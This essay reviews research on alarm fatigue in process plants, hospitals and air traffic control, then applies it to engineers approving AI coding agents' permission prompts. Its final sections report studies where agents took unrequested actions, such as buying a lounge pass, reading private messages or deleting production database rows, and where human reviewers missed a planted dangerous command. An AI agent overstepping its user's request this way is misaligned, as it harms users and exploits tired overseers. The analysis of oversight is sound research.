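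According to Chemical Processing, the professionals took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest. A queue began to form at 30 alarms per ten minutes. Consistent with this, Buddaraju found a statistically significant difference in response time between 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes.

The trouble started there because alarms were arriving faster than an operator could handle them. At 30 alarms in ten minutes, a new one arrives every 20 seconds. An operator who handles them one at a time and spends 26 seconds on each will have finished 23 after ten minutes, with seven waiting. After an hour at this rate, 42 would be waiting. At 25 alarms in ten minutes, one arrives every 24 seconds, and an operator who takes slightly less than that on each can just keep up.

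Comparing the rates is complicated because Buddaraju used the chronological display at 15, 20 and 25 alarms and the categorical one at 20, 25 and 30. The slowest times therefore came from the categorical display, which was supposed to help. An operator with a plain chronological list might have fallen behind at a lower rate, but nobody tested that list at 30 alarms.

With the 80% ceiling, an operator who takes 26 seconds per alarm could handle about 18 alarms in ten minutes, nearly twice the published limit. The gap between 26 and 49 seconds probably has a lot to do with the task, because a refinery upset in full simulator training leaves more to diagnose than a pipeline exercise built around answering alarms. Treating either number as a constant of human performance would be a mistake.

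### Which alarms suffer first

At twenty alarms in ten minutes, the students maintained better response times for higher-priority alarms by neglecting the low-priority ones. The professionals did the same at the higher rates, responding to high- and medium-priority alarms in about the usual time while spending less time on the rest.

This is sensible behaviour if the priorities are right. But VanCamp notes that some plants leave priorities at their default settings, and others use the highest priority so freely that it stops meaning much. An operator who ignores low-priority alarms in such a plant is guessing which alarms matter. Ignoring low-priority alarms can also hide overload, because response times to the most important alarms may look healthy well after the operator has begun to ignore others. If coding agents present harmless and dangerous commands in the same way, an engineer has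 no priorities to sort by and can save time only by reading everything less carefully.

### Displays and experience

Grouping alarms by priority made the students significantly faster when they faced twenty alarms in ten minutes. It helped the professionals less, although 80% of them preferred it. Their average times were shorter with grouping, but Buddaraju found that the difference was not statistically significant.

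Strobhar and Harvey offer two explanations in Chemical Processing. Professionals may need less help, and they also had fewer urgent alarms to pick out of the list, so grouping couldn't help them much. At 30 alarms in ten minutes, 5% high priority means one or two urgent alarms, while the students had three or more even at ten alarms.

Datta (2014) continued the work in *Effect of different alarm interfaces on controller response*, with 31 participants and a third, revised version of the categorical display. At ten and twenty alarms in ten minutes, people using the revised version acknowledged and responded to alarms sooner and made fewer mistakes. The number of alarms a person can handle thus depends partly on how they are presented, which a fixed limit does not account for.

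Experience made a larger difference, but only at the higher alarm rate. The professionals also ran the students' scenarios at ten and twenty alarms in ten minutes. The two groups performed about the same at ten alarms, but the professionals were about twice as fast at twenty. Strobhar and Harvey conclude that a veteran and a novice will be hard to tell apart when there are few alarms.

The professionals may have been less than twice as quick at each alarm, because small differences in handling time add up when alarms queue. Suppose an alarm arrives every 30 seconds, and a professional needs 28 seconds to handle it while a student needs 35. The professional always finishes in time, but the student falls five seconds further behind with each alarm, so the twentieth waits 95 seconds before the student gets to it. The student's response time for that alarm is several times the professional's,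 even though the student takes only a quarter longer to handle each one.

### Are the limits too strict?

Strobhar and Harvey call the ISA and EEMUA limits "conservative", meaning that operators at a plant that meets them should be able to manage the alarms. The evidence for this is good but limited. Students were no slower at ten alarms in ten minutes than at one, and professionals did not fall behind until between 25 and 30. Experienced operators could probably handle more alarms than the limits allow.

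The journal version of the student experiment, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (2015), sounds stricter because it recommends no more than one alarm per minute, along with a categorical display. The two positions are compatible. Ten alarms in ten minutes was the highest rate at which the students showed no loss, so a cautious designer would stop there, but this doesn't mean that operators fail at eleven.

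The upset limit can fairly be called "conservative", because the experiments reproduced the situation it covers, in which alarms are the main work. The case for calling the steady-running limit conservative is much weaker. EEMUA rates more than five alarms in ten minutes as likely over-demanding, and neither five nor ten slowed anyone in the experiment. But the students had no other tasks, and the steady limit is meant to leave operators time for the rest of their work.

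Strobhar and Harvey deliberately set monitoring, administration, communication and all other tasks to zero to find the upper limit of the workload from alarms alone. They add that any published target should include the amount of other work it assumes, because alarm rates have limited meaning in isolation. For example, if other duties take up half of an operator's time and total workload is still limited to 80%, 180 seconds in every ten minutes are left for alarms. That is enough for about seven alarms at 26 seconds each, or between three and four at 49 seconds.

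Another weakness is that the runs were short. Each student run lasted ten minutes, which is not enough time for a small backlog to grow into a large one. The professionals worked for an hour at a time and handled 25 alarms every ten minutes throughout, which is more than Hollifield's warning about sustained high rates would suggest, perhaps because the alarms were simple. An hour is still a small part of a shift, and none of these runs could show the effect of weeks of such shifts.

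Another problem with the 49-second calculation and the queue is that both count alarms one by one, and operators often don't work that way. Stanton and colleagues cite a 1972 study in which seven alarms came up at once. The skilled operator never seemed to use more than four of them, and often used only one. If one failure sets off thirty alarms, an operator who recognises the pattern may have a single problem to solve. Thirty unrelated alarms would be far more work, even at the same alarm rate.

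### Rate without relevance

In the Louisiana experiments, nearly every alarm was worth answering, but in a fertiliser plant studied in 1983, only 7% of alarms led the operator to do anything. Cutting nuisance alarms both lowers the alarm rate and raises the share of alarms that are useful, so if operators then perform better, either change could be the reason.

Stanton, Harrison and colleagues separated the two in a laboratory study, *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*. They had 45 people watch a list of messages from a real power plant and click to classify each one as one of four target alarms or a non-target. A new message came every one, four or eight seconds, and 2%, 6% or 10% of the messages were targets. Between messages, the participants judged whether pairs of rotated figures matched, a stand-in for an operator's background monitoring.

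People detected targets less well when messages arrived every second than when they arrived every four or eight seconds. The share of targets had no significant effect, and neither rate nor share changed performance on the rotated figures. Too many messages can therefore harm detection regardless of what proportion of them matter, which is good evidence that overload is a separate mechanism.

The experiment is weak evidence that useless alarms do no harm. Even in the best condition, nine messages in ten were irrelevant, so no participant saw a list of mostly relevant messages. Each combination of rate and share had only five participants, too few to detect a modest effect. The instructions told participants to classify every message, so they had little chance to stop looking, as tired operators do.

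One message every four seconds is 150 in ten minutes, fifteen times the limit for an upset, yet people did no worse at that rate than at half of it. Stanton and colleagues also report a 1994 experiment with a more realistic simulation, in which control-room operators could comfortably handle fifteen messages a minute as long as they had no other tasks. Sorting a message takes a glance, while handling an alarm means working out what is wrong, acting on it and checking that the action worked. An engineer can likewise click through approval prompts too fast to understand what the commands do.

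### What a rate limit can predict

A rate limit predicts when a backlog will form. Applying one to a new job requires knowing how fast the alarms arrive, how long each takes to handle and how much time other work leaves free. A rough guess is sometimes enough, as it would be for the flood at Milford Haven, but the details matter more when the alarm rate is close to the limit. In *From managing to optimizing alarms*, Slaugenhaupt writes that how many alarms are too many depends on the urgency, importance and complexity of the required response, and on the operator's skill.

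The figure of ten alarms in ten minutes therefore doesn't apply directly to engineers interrupted by AI agents. The same method can produce a figure for them if it uses handling times measured on real requests and allows a realistic amount of time for their own work.

These calculations cannot detect a loss of trust in the alarms. One alarm every ten minutes is within every rate limit in the table, even if 68 of the 72 alarms in a twelve-hour shift need no response. At 49 seconds each, all 72 take less than an hour, so the operator has time to check every one properly but may have stopped expecting them to matter.

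## Why do people stop responding to alarms?

Three common explanations for why people stop responding to alarms are that they no longer trust the alarms, that they have got used to them, and that they are too busy.

### Distrust, habituation and workload

If operators stop responding because they have learned to distrust alarms, their response rate should depend on precision, the share of earlier alarms that mattered. They would keep responding to an hourly alarm that is always right and stop responding to a monthly alarm that is nearly always wrong.

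Habituation is learning in which the response to a stimulus weakens with repetition. People who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains without deciding that trains are unimportant. If habituation is why people stop responding to alarms, they should respond less over time even when every alarm is valid. Their response should also recover after a long break or when the alarm's sound or appearance changes, although neither makes a bad alarm more trustworthy.

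If workload is the cause, people don't respond to alarms because they are busy with other tasks. Their response rate should fall when they are busy and recover as soon as they are free, no matter how many false alarms they have had.

Distrust and habituation both produce alarm fatigue, while the workload explanation describes overload from the operator's side. The three are hard to separate in practice because the worst alarms tend to be useless, repetitive and time-consuming at once. Campbell Brown (1997) reports in *Synopsis*, a summary of an engineering colloquium on alarm floods, that 70 of the about 11,000 alarms at the Sizewell B nuclear power station produced half of all the alerts in March 1997. An operator who ignored those 70 could have done so for any of the three reasons.

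### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Precision, the share of alarms that need a response, depends on three numbers. The base rate *b* is how often the event occurs. The hit rate *h* is the share of events that set off the alarm. The false-alarm rate *f* is the share of checks with no event that set it off.

precision = (b × h) ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

The part before the division sign gives the true alarms, and the part after it gives all alarms.

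Suppose a monitor checks a pump 100,000 times, and the pump has a fault that needs attention in 100 of those checks, a base rate of 0.1%. The monitor catches 95% of the faults and raises a false alarm in 2% of the other checks. It produces 95 true alarms and 1,998 false ones, so its precision, the share of alarms that are true, is 4.5%. If the pump had a fault in 10% of checks, the same monitor would have a precision of 84%.

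The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to below 0.1% for at least half of the alarms in the first case to be true. If engineers replaced the pump with a more reliable one, the base rate would drop and an even smaller share of the alarms would be true, even though the monitor had not changed.

In the example, the false-alarm rate is 2%, but more than 95% of the alarms are false. People use "false-alarm rate" for both figures, which causes confusion. The event in the formula must be a situation that needs a response, so an accurate alarm about a harmless condition counts as false.

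Computer security has the same problem on a larger scale. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) credits the security researcher Axelsson with showing that even a very accurate detector produces an unacceptable number of false alarms when attacks are rare. It also cites measurements from one large organisation, where only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack, so an analyst there could work for a long time without seeing one that was.

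### Acting on an alarm and relying on its silence

Making an alarm less sensitive reduces false alarms but causes it to miss more real events. These two kinds of error affect people differently. The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) from reliance (relaxing when it is silent).

An operator complies with a pipe-leak alarm by looking for a leak when it sounds, and relies on it by not continually checking the flow readings while it is quiet. False alarms give the operator a reason to comply less, and missed leaks give a reason to rely less. Likewise, an engineer relies on a coding agent's silence if they stop watching it because they expect it to ask when it is unsure.

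The two kinds of trust are not fully independent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had people do a tracking task while an imperfect aid helped them monitor a system. Misses appeared to reduce only reliance, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and hurt overall performance more. This makes sense if people who get too many false alarms decide that the aid is unreliable in general and start checking everything themselves.

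Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, concluded instead that systems prone to misses appear to hurt performance and that some extra false alarms are justified. In their experiment with a cockpit display that warned of other aircraft, a system that gave four false alarms for every miss improved people's accuracy and their performance on a concurrent task.

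I don't think one of these experiments has to be wrong.

A false alarm is a minor interruption if the person can dismiss it with a glance at the display, but a much bigger one if they have to abandon another task to investigate. When an alarm fails to sound for a real problem, the harm depends on whether the person would have noticed the problem unaided.

### Crying wolf in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz gave the problem its popular name in *Cry Wolf* (1984). In the basic experiment, the experimenter told people they would receive an electric shock at a set time, then cancelled it. When the experimenter threatened them with another shock, their heart rate and other signs of fear rose less than before. A single cancelled threat was enough to cause this drop, which Breznitz attributed to a loss of credibility. But Breznitz measured fear, and a less frightened operator may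 still respond correctly to an alarm.

In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), people worked on a main task while alarms of differing reliability went off. About 90% of them matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, so if a quarter of the alarms were true, they answered roughly a quarter. The remaining 10% or so answered either all of the alarms or none.

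Probability matching is a poor strategy when the alarms look alike. If 25 out of 100 alarms are true, a person who answers 25 at random will catch about six of the true ones and miss about 19. Answering every alarm would catch all 25, while answering none would save the effort. Matching is more sensible when people can tell from other information which alarms are likely to be true, as they often can outside the laboratory.

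Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) varied the precision of a warning and measured response time. People responded more slowly when the warning was less likely to be right. A low-precision alarm can therefore delay responses even if people eventually answer it, and the delay would not appear in a log that records only whether someone responded.

These results favour distrust over habituation, because habituation would weaken the response to a repeated alarm whether it was true or not. They seem to conflict with the experiment by Stanton and colleagues, in which the share of relevant messages made no difference to detection, but those participants had to classify every message and so could not act on any distrust by ignoring some.

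### When an imperfect aid is worse than none

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, pooled earlier experiments that compared people's performance with and without an aid, and related the difference to the aid's reliability. The break-even point was a reliability of about 70%, below which people did worse with the aid than without it.

An unreliable aid can do harm because people often keep depending on it when they could ignore it. Wickens and Colcombe note that people may do this even when the aid's reliability is below about 75%. Wickens and Dixon found that reliability mattered more when workload was high. Busy people depended on the aid to keep up with their other tasks, so its errors hurt them more.

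The 70% figure refers to reliability, which in this research generally means the share of all the aid's judgements that are right, including its correct silences, rather than the share of its alarms that are true (precision). The pump monitor in the example above is right in 98% of its checks, far above the break-even point, yet fewer than one in twenty of its alarms are true. Reliability and precision were closer together in the experiments, which mostly used events that were much more common than faults in a well-run plant. The review therefore does not show that an alarm is harmful as soon as 30% of its warnings are false.

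### Nurses and bedside monitors

Hospitals are a good place to study alarm fatigue because bedside monitors produce a huge number of alarms, very few of which need action. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Up to six cameras in each room recorded the patient, the monitor and anyone who came to look. Research assistants and physicians then judged whether each alarm was actionable, meaning that it was correct and led, or should have led, to an intervention or consultation at the bedside.

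In intensive care, 12.9% of the alarms for clinical conditions were actionable, compared with 1.0% on the general ward. The researchers then measured how long the nurse took to enter the room or look in through a window or door when a potentially critical alarm went off with no clinician in the room. They compared these times with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

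| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: modelled response time | General ward: modelled response time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The pattern looks like a clear case of alarm fatigue, although in the observed times on the ward, only the slower responses took longer. The median response was 9.8 minutes in the group with the fewest useless alarms and 8.3 minutes in the group with the most. Nurses answered three-quarters of the alarms within 17.8 minutes in the first group and within 57.6 minutes in the last. The groups with 80 or more useless alarms were also small, with 27 critical alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

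Bonafide and colleagues acknowledged that they had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness. A patient whose monitor goes off 80 times in two hours might be in a busy part of the ward, where nurses would respond slowly anyway. Slow responses could also cause more useless alarms, because a loose sensor keeps setting off alarms until a nurse fixes it.

The same group later filmed 551 hours of care and captured 11,745 alarms. This time, the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours did not predict how quickly nurses responded. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) lists factors that did matter, including the severity of the patient's condition, the number of patients per nurse, and physical and mental fatigue. Response time rose by 15% with each hour of the shift, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times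 vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. If that increase compounds, a nurse would take about three times as long to respond after eight hours as at the start of the shift.

Nurses were also much quicker when they had reason to think an alarm was serious. They responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for others. If a patient had already had an alarm that required intervention, they took 5.5 minutes instead of 10.7. (HealthExec's summary has these last two figures the wrong way round.)

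Nurses' distrust of alarms is more selective than the distrust seen in the laboratory. They estimate whether each alarm is likely to matter for that patient, rather than responding to all alarms at the same rate. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where the group works, reports that response times averaged seven minutes overall but less than one minute for actionable alarms. So a slow average does not show that nurses are missing emergencies.

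The same caution applies to the high numbers of ignored alarms. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) describes a study by Schondelmeyer and colleagues in which nurses on a general paediatric unit did not respond to 67% of monitor alarms. The nurses often found that no further assessment or intervention was necessary. If only 1% of alarms are clinically important, a nurse who ignores two-thirds of them may still be answering far more than needed. The harm depends on whether the ignored alarms include the important ones.

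The larger Philadelphia study is evidence against fatigue that builds up over a couple of hours of useless alarms, but it can't rule out fatigue that builds up over years. Its researchers suggested that long-term exposure may matter more. That is plausible, but a fair test would need nurses with very different histories of alarm exposure, and nurses at one hospital have all spent their time there among the same kind of monitors.

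People can ignore alarms without feeling fatigued. In the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), some staff described less fatigue from alerts of little use. One explained that they did not rely on those alerts and so felt no fatigue from them. A questionnaire about feeling tired of alerts could therefore give reassuring results where people have stopped reading them.

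### Clinicians and repeated reminders

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested the explanations against each other. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York. The clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

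The researchers measured overload in three ways: the amount of work, its complexity, and the share of alerts that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. They tested for desensitisation, their word for habituation, by checking whether clinicians accepted a new reminder less often as the months passed.

- **Amount of work.** Neither the number of patients nor the number of visits per year had any clear relationship with acceptance.
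- **Reminders per visit.** With each additional reminder per visit, the likelihood of accepting any one of them was 30% lower. Starting from an acceptance rate of 20%, that would mean 14% with one more reminder and about 10% with two.
- **Repeats.** For every five percentage points more repeats among a clinician's reminders, acceptance was 10% lower.
- **Time.** Of six new reminders, only one showed an early peak followed by a fall. It was for flu vaccination, and patients who came in later in the season had probably had the vaccine elsewhere.

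Ancker and colleagues concluded that complex work and uninformative alerts cause fatigue, but that exposure over time alone does not. Their evidence against the slow form of habituation is useful but limited, since it covers only six reminders and 46 clinicians. The clinicians had also seen thousands of similar reminders before the new ones were introduced, so they may already have become used to the whole category.

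The numbers of patients and visits per year showed no effect, but that is not strong evidence against workload as an explanation. Those totals depend heavily on whether a clinician works full time, and a part-time doctor can be just as rushed during a visit.

The finding about repeated reminders fits distrust better than overload. Clinicians learn little from a reminder they have already considered, and the researchers suggest that clinicians may be matching their response to the likely benefit. Clinicians who had dismissed the first reminder for a patient dismissed later ones for that patient 87.9% of the time, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted the first. A clinician who had a good reason to dismiss the first reminder may still have that reason when the next one appears.

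However, if ignored reminders come back at the next visit and those acted on do not, clinicians who ignore reminders will accumulate more of them, and more repeats. The association would then exist even if repetition had no effect on anyone, a complication like the one with the loose sensor. Only an experiment that changed the number of repeats could settle whether repetition has an effect.

Other hospital studies have mixed results. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which clinicians' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. That looks like habituation, but clinicians may also have learned that the alerts seldom led to a suitable patient. Ancker and colleagues also cite an influential review that found no relationship between the number of drug alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. By contrast, a randomised trial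 of public health messages found that each extra message per week reduced the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. Random assignment makes this good evidence that volume matters, at least for memory.

Removing irrelevant alerts can lower the override rate without changing how people respond to the rest. At one children's hospital, pharmacists overrode 93% of drug-interaction alerts before staff retired the irrelevant ones, and 86% afterwards. The pharmacists may have started taking the alerts more seriously, but the drop alone doesn't show this. If they had overridden 93 out of 100 alerts and the hospital had removed 50 of those 93, they would have overridden 43 of the remaining 50, which is also 86%, without changing their behaviour.

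### Air traffic controllers

The best evidence that false alarms don't always make people ignore true ones comes from air traffic control. A controller's radar system raises a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed aircraft tracks and controllers' actions around 495 alerts from real operations. It classified 45% of the alerts as false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% between control centres.

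Controllers at the centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored more true alerts or responded more slowly, as would be expected if they had learned to distrust the alerts. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

The most likely explanation is that the controllers did not need the alert to find out about the conflict. They were already watching the same aircraft, so they could judge an alert almost at once and safely ignore a false one. A nurse outside the room has much less information for judging an alarm. The controllers' alerts were also true far more often, 42% of the time even at the worst centre, compared with 1% on the children's ward. The study shows that people can tolerate many false alarms when they have a good independent view of the situation, but it doesn't show what happens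 when nearly all of the alarms are false.

That distinction also matters for a coding agent's requests, because an engineer who has been working on something else has no such view of what the agent is doing.

### What the process industry has measured

The process industry wrote the rules on nuisance alarms but has little direct evidence on how they change operators' behaviour. The main field study is a survey that Britain's HSE commissioned in the 1990s. Bransby and Jenkinson (1997), in *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries*, reported significant shortcomings at a number of the plants they visited. According to Campbell Brown, the visits covered four refineries, five chemical plants, three power stations, a pharmaceutical plant and a gas terminal. Many had high alarm rates, repeating alarms, alarms from out-of-service equipment, and alarms of little operational significance.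 Operators sometimes accepted alarms "blindly".

Alarm fatigue could explain blind acceptance, but so could having too many alarms and too little time. The survey found useless alarms and blind acceptance at the same kinds of plant. It did not measure whether operators responded worse to true alarms as the number of useless ones rose.

Two experiments on reducing alarms didn't follow operators for long enough to show whether they would regain trust in the alarms that remained. In one, a 1989 study described by Stanton and colleagues, Sanquist and Fujita compared a conventional alarm display with an advanced one that used colour coding and removed 80% of the alarms. With the advanced display, operators took more control actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control. The other, a 1985 study of a different alarm-reduction system, also failed to show better performance. One possible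 reason is that operators use alarms to follow what a plant is doing, even when they don't act on them. If so, removing an alarm that prompts no action may also remove useful information.

Even the precision of a plant's alarms is hard to establish. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, tested the questionnaire that EEMUA recommends, in which operators sort each alarm into one of five categories from "action" to "nuisance". Qualified operators from a British plant went through one of two simulated scenarios and rated the same alarms in the same order. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.175 in one scenario and 0.196 in the other. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 even for tentative conclusions.

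The operators' individual ratings differed widely. For one alarm, two of the 13 operators said it called for action, three said it called for a check, three said they had merely noted it, and five said it was of little use. If trained operators with the same screens and scenario can't agree on whether an alarm was useful, a single figure for a plant's alarm precision depends heavily on which operators rate the alarms. Two operators could also learn to distrust the same alarms to different degrees.

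Desensitisation is much better measured in hospitals and laboratories than in process plants, where the evidence is mostly alarm counts and operators' own accounts. The gap matters for safety because engineers who calculate accident risk often assume that an operator will fail to respond properly to an alarm one time in ten. Atkinson points out that they do so without any real justification. The figure may well be too optimistic for an operator who has spent years acknowledging meaningless alarms.

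## Do engineers check less carefully when an AI agent asks often?

In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic approval the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers, and published an experiment to justify the change. The experiment measured whether a person who has answered many harmless requests will still stop a harmful one, which process plants have hardly measured.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

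Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers. They worked in a test environment where the agent regularly stopped to ask permission for its commands. Partway through each session, a prompt for a clearly dangerous command replaced a routine one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

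Testers stopped the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions. The catch rate, or the share of truly bad actions that a human reviewer stops, was 13.6%. Testers who saw the command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a model, instead of the user, reviews each action. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that a human had approved. Humans blocked only six that auto mode let through. A check that refused every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in these sessions.

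### How much of the failure comes from repetition?

Alarm fatigue can explain only a small share of the misses in this experiment. Testers caught 17% of dangerous commands when they had seen few prompts and 5% after their fiftieth, a drop of about 70%. If everyone had stayed at the early rate, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, so the decline accounts for about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. Among testers past their fiftieth prompt, about 95 in 100 missed the command, and about 83 in 100 would have missed it even at the early rate.

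This calculation treats the early testers as fresh, but they may not have been. Anyone who already used coding agents at work could have arrived with a habit of clicking "approve". In that case, some of the early failure would also be due to fatigue, caused by months of earlier prompts.

Other explanations for the low starting point don't involve fatigue. A tester may have read the command without recognising the danger, or recognised it and not cared because the environment contained nothing of theirs. The catch rate doesn't distinguish between these cases.

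The decline within the session has two plausible causes, habituation and learned distrust. The prompts were repetitive, which should produce habituation. They were also harmless, so a tester had good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for learning from a run of outcomes, gives an idea of how quickly that expectation can form. For someone with no prior view, the chance that the next prompt is dangerous after *n* harmless ones is

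chance = 1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

After five harmless prompts, the estimated chance that the next one is harmful is one in seven, and after fifty it is one in 52. A tester who gave each prompt attention in proportion to that chance would check far less carefully after fifty prompts, even without being tired or bored.

An operator who distrusts an alarm thinks it is often wrong. Engineers who approve permission prompts without checking them carefully distrust the prompts in a different sense, since they usually trust the agent but no longer believe that a prompt signals danger. A more reliable agent therefore makes its prompts less worth reading, just as a more reliable pump lowers the precision of its monitor.

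Overload is the least likely cause, because the agent waits for each answer. Some testers may still have hurried to finish.

### How far to trust the experiment

The overall catch rate of 13.6% is much more certain than the decline, because with 1,053 testers its margin of sampling error is only about two percentage points.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Anthropic does not say whether the command's position in the session was random. If quick clickers got through more prompts than careful readers, more of them would be in the group past fifty prompts, and that group's catch rate would be lower even if nobody's attention had declined. Later prompts could also have come with harder tasks. Anthropic doesn't give the size of either group. If 100 testers had passed the fifty-prompt mark and five had stopped the command, the true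 rate could be from about 2% to 11%.

It's also not entirely clear who the testers were. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in a chart caption, which Willison (2026) quotes in a commentary with the same title as Anthropic's text, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The difference matters because a professional software tester who rarely uses a command line might not recognise a destructive command.

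The artificial setting could bias the result either way, because people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated and less when they have nothing to lose. An engineer with unsaved work in the folder would probably check more carefully. But even if engineers on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

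Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the experiment supports a product decision that the company had an interest in making. Anthropic also chose the dangerous commands and the comparison. These are good reasons to want an independent replication with a randomly placed command. But a bias would have to be very large to explain a miss rate of 86%, so they don't justify dismissing the result.

### What a 97% approval rate means

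Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve reflexively, but concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate alone is almost useless as a measure of attention. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous and users refuse nothing else. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, and one who caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands would approve 99.99%. Nobody could use a log of approvals to tell them apart. The real rate of 97% is lower than the perfect reviewer's, so in this example most of the real refusals would have to be for reasons other than danger, such as a command being merely a bad idea.

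Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, thirteen times the rate for individual commands. People who had become numb to every request would not reject so many plans. Users seem to save their attention for requests where a refusal is likely to be useful, so learned distrust of the prompts is a more likely explanation than general exhaustion.

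But this comparison has weaknesses too. Plans may be wrong more often than commands. Rejecting a plan can be an ordinary way of asking for changes, and a plan arrives when the engineer is already thinking about the task. Users who ask for plans may also be more careful in general.

Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how agents ask for approval and finds that plans and previews of file changes give the user the most information. Most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on one line, which gives the least. Even a rested engineer may approve a command because they can't work out what it will do.

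Anthropic also looked at what gets past manual approval in real work. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. People do therefore let serious harm through outside the laboratory, though the rate in ordinary use would be far lower because these sessions had all been flagged. Users also choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

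### Do people check better when an agent asks less?

If frequent prompts make people careless, people who receive fewer prompts should check each one more carefully. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a relevant experiment, although its 113 participants did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

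| | Approve every action | Model screens first | User sets rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approval of unrequested actions, when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setting rules |

The model let eight of the necessary actions through and asked about the other ten actions, including all seven unrequested ones. This group received little more than half as many prompts as people who were asked about every action, and 70% of their prompts should have been refused, compared with 39%. They also spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds instead of 8, but approved no fewer of the unrequested actions.

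People who set their own rules did worse. They could set each of four kinds of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan points out that this group saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about, so the comparison can't show why they approved more.

Eighteen prompts in about ten minutes are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment does not test how people respond after fifty. Some approvals were also reasonable. Nearly everyone allowed a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome even though the task did not require it. Still, the experiment is evidence against the idea that cutting prompts will by itself make people check better. With so few prompts, poor decisions seem to have come from poor judgement or agreement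 with the assistant, rather than a lack of attention.

Participants who were asked to approve every action still blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, compared with a 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment. The tasks were very different, but two of the differences fit the explanations above. Bad requests were common in Yan's simulated day, so participants had no reason to start treating prompts as harmless. The prompts also described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient.

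Some direct evidence supports the idea that clearer prompts help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), some reviewers saw a summary of what the pending action would lead to, while others saw a log with the same evidence. Reviewers who saw the summary made fewer unsafe approvals, showed better understanding and decided faster, though the sample was too small to be sure about the difference in approvals.

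### What engineers say about their own checking

Logs record what people click but not why. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

Of those 107, 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. The researchers suspect the true share is higher, since people may not notice or admit such a change.

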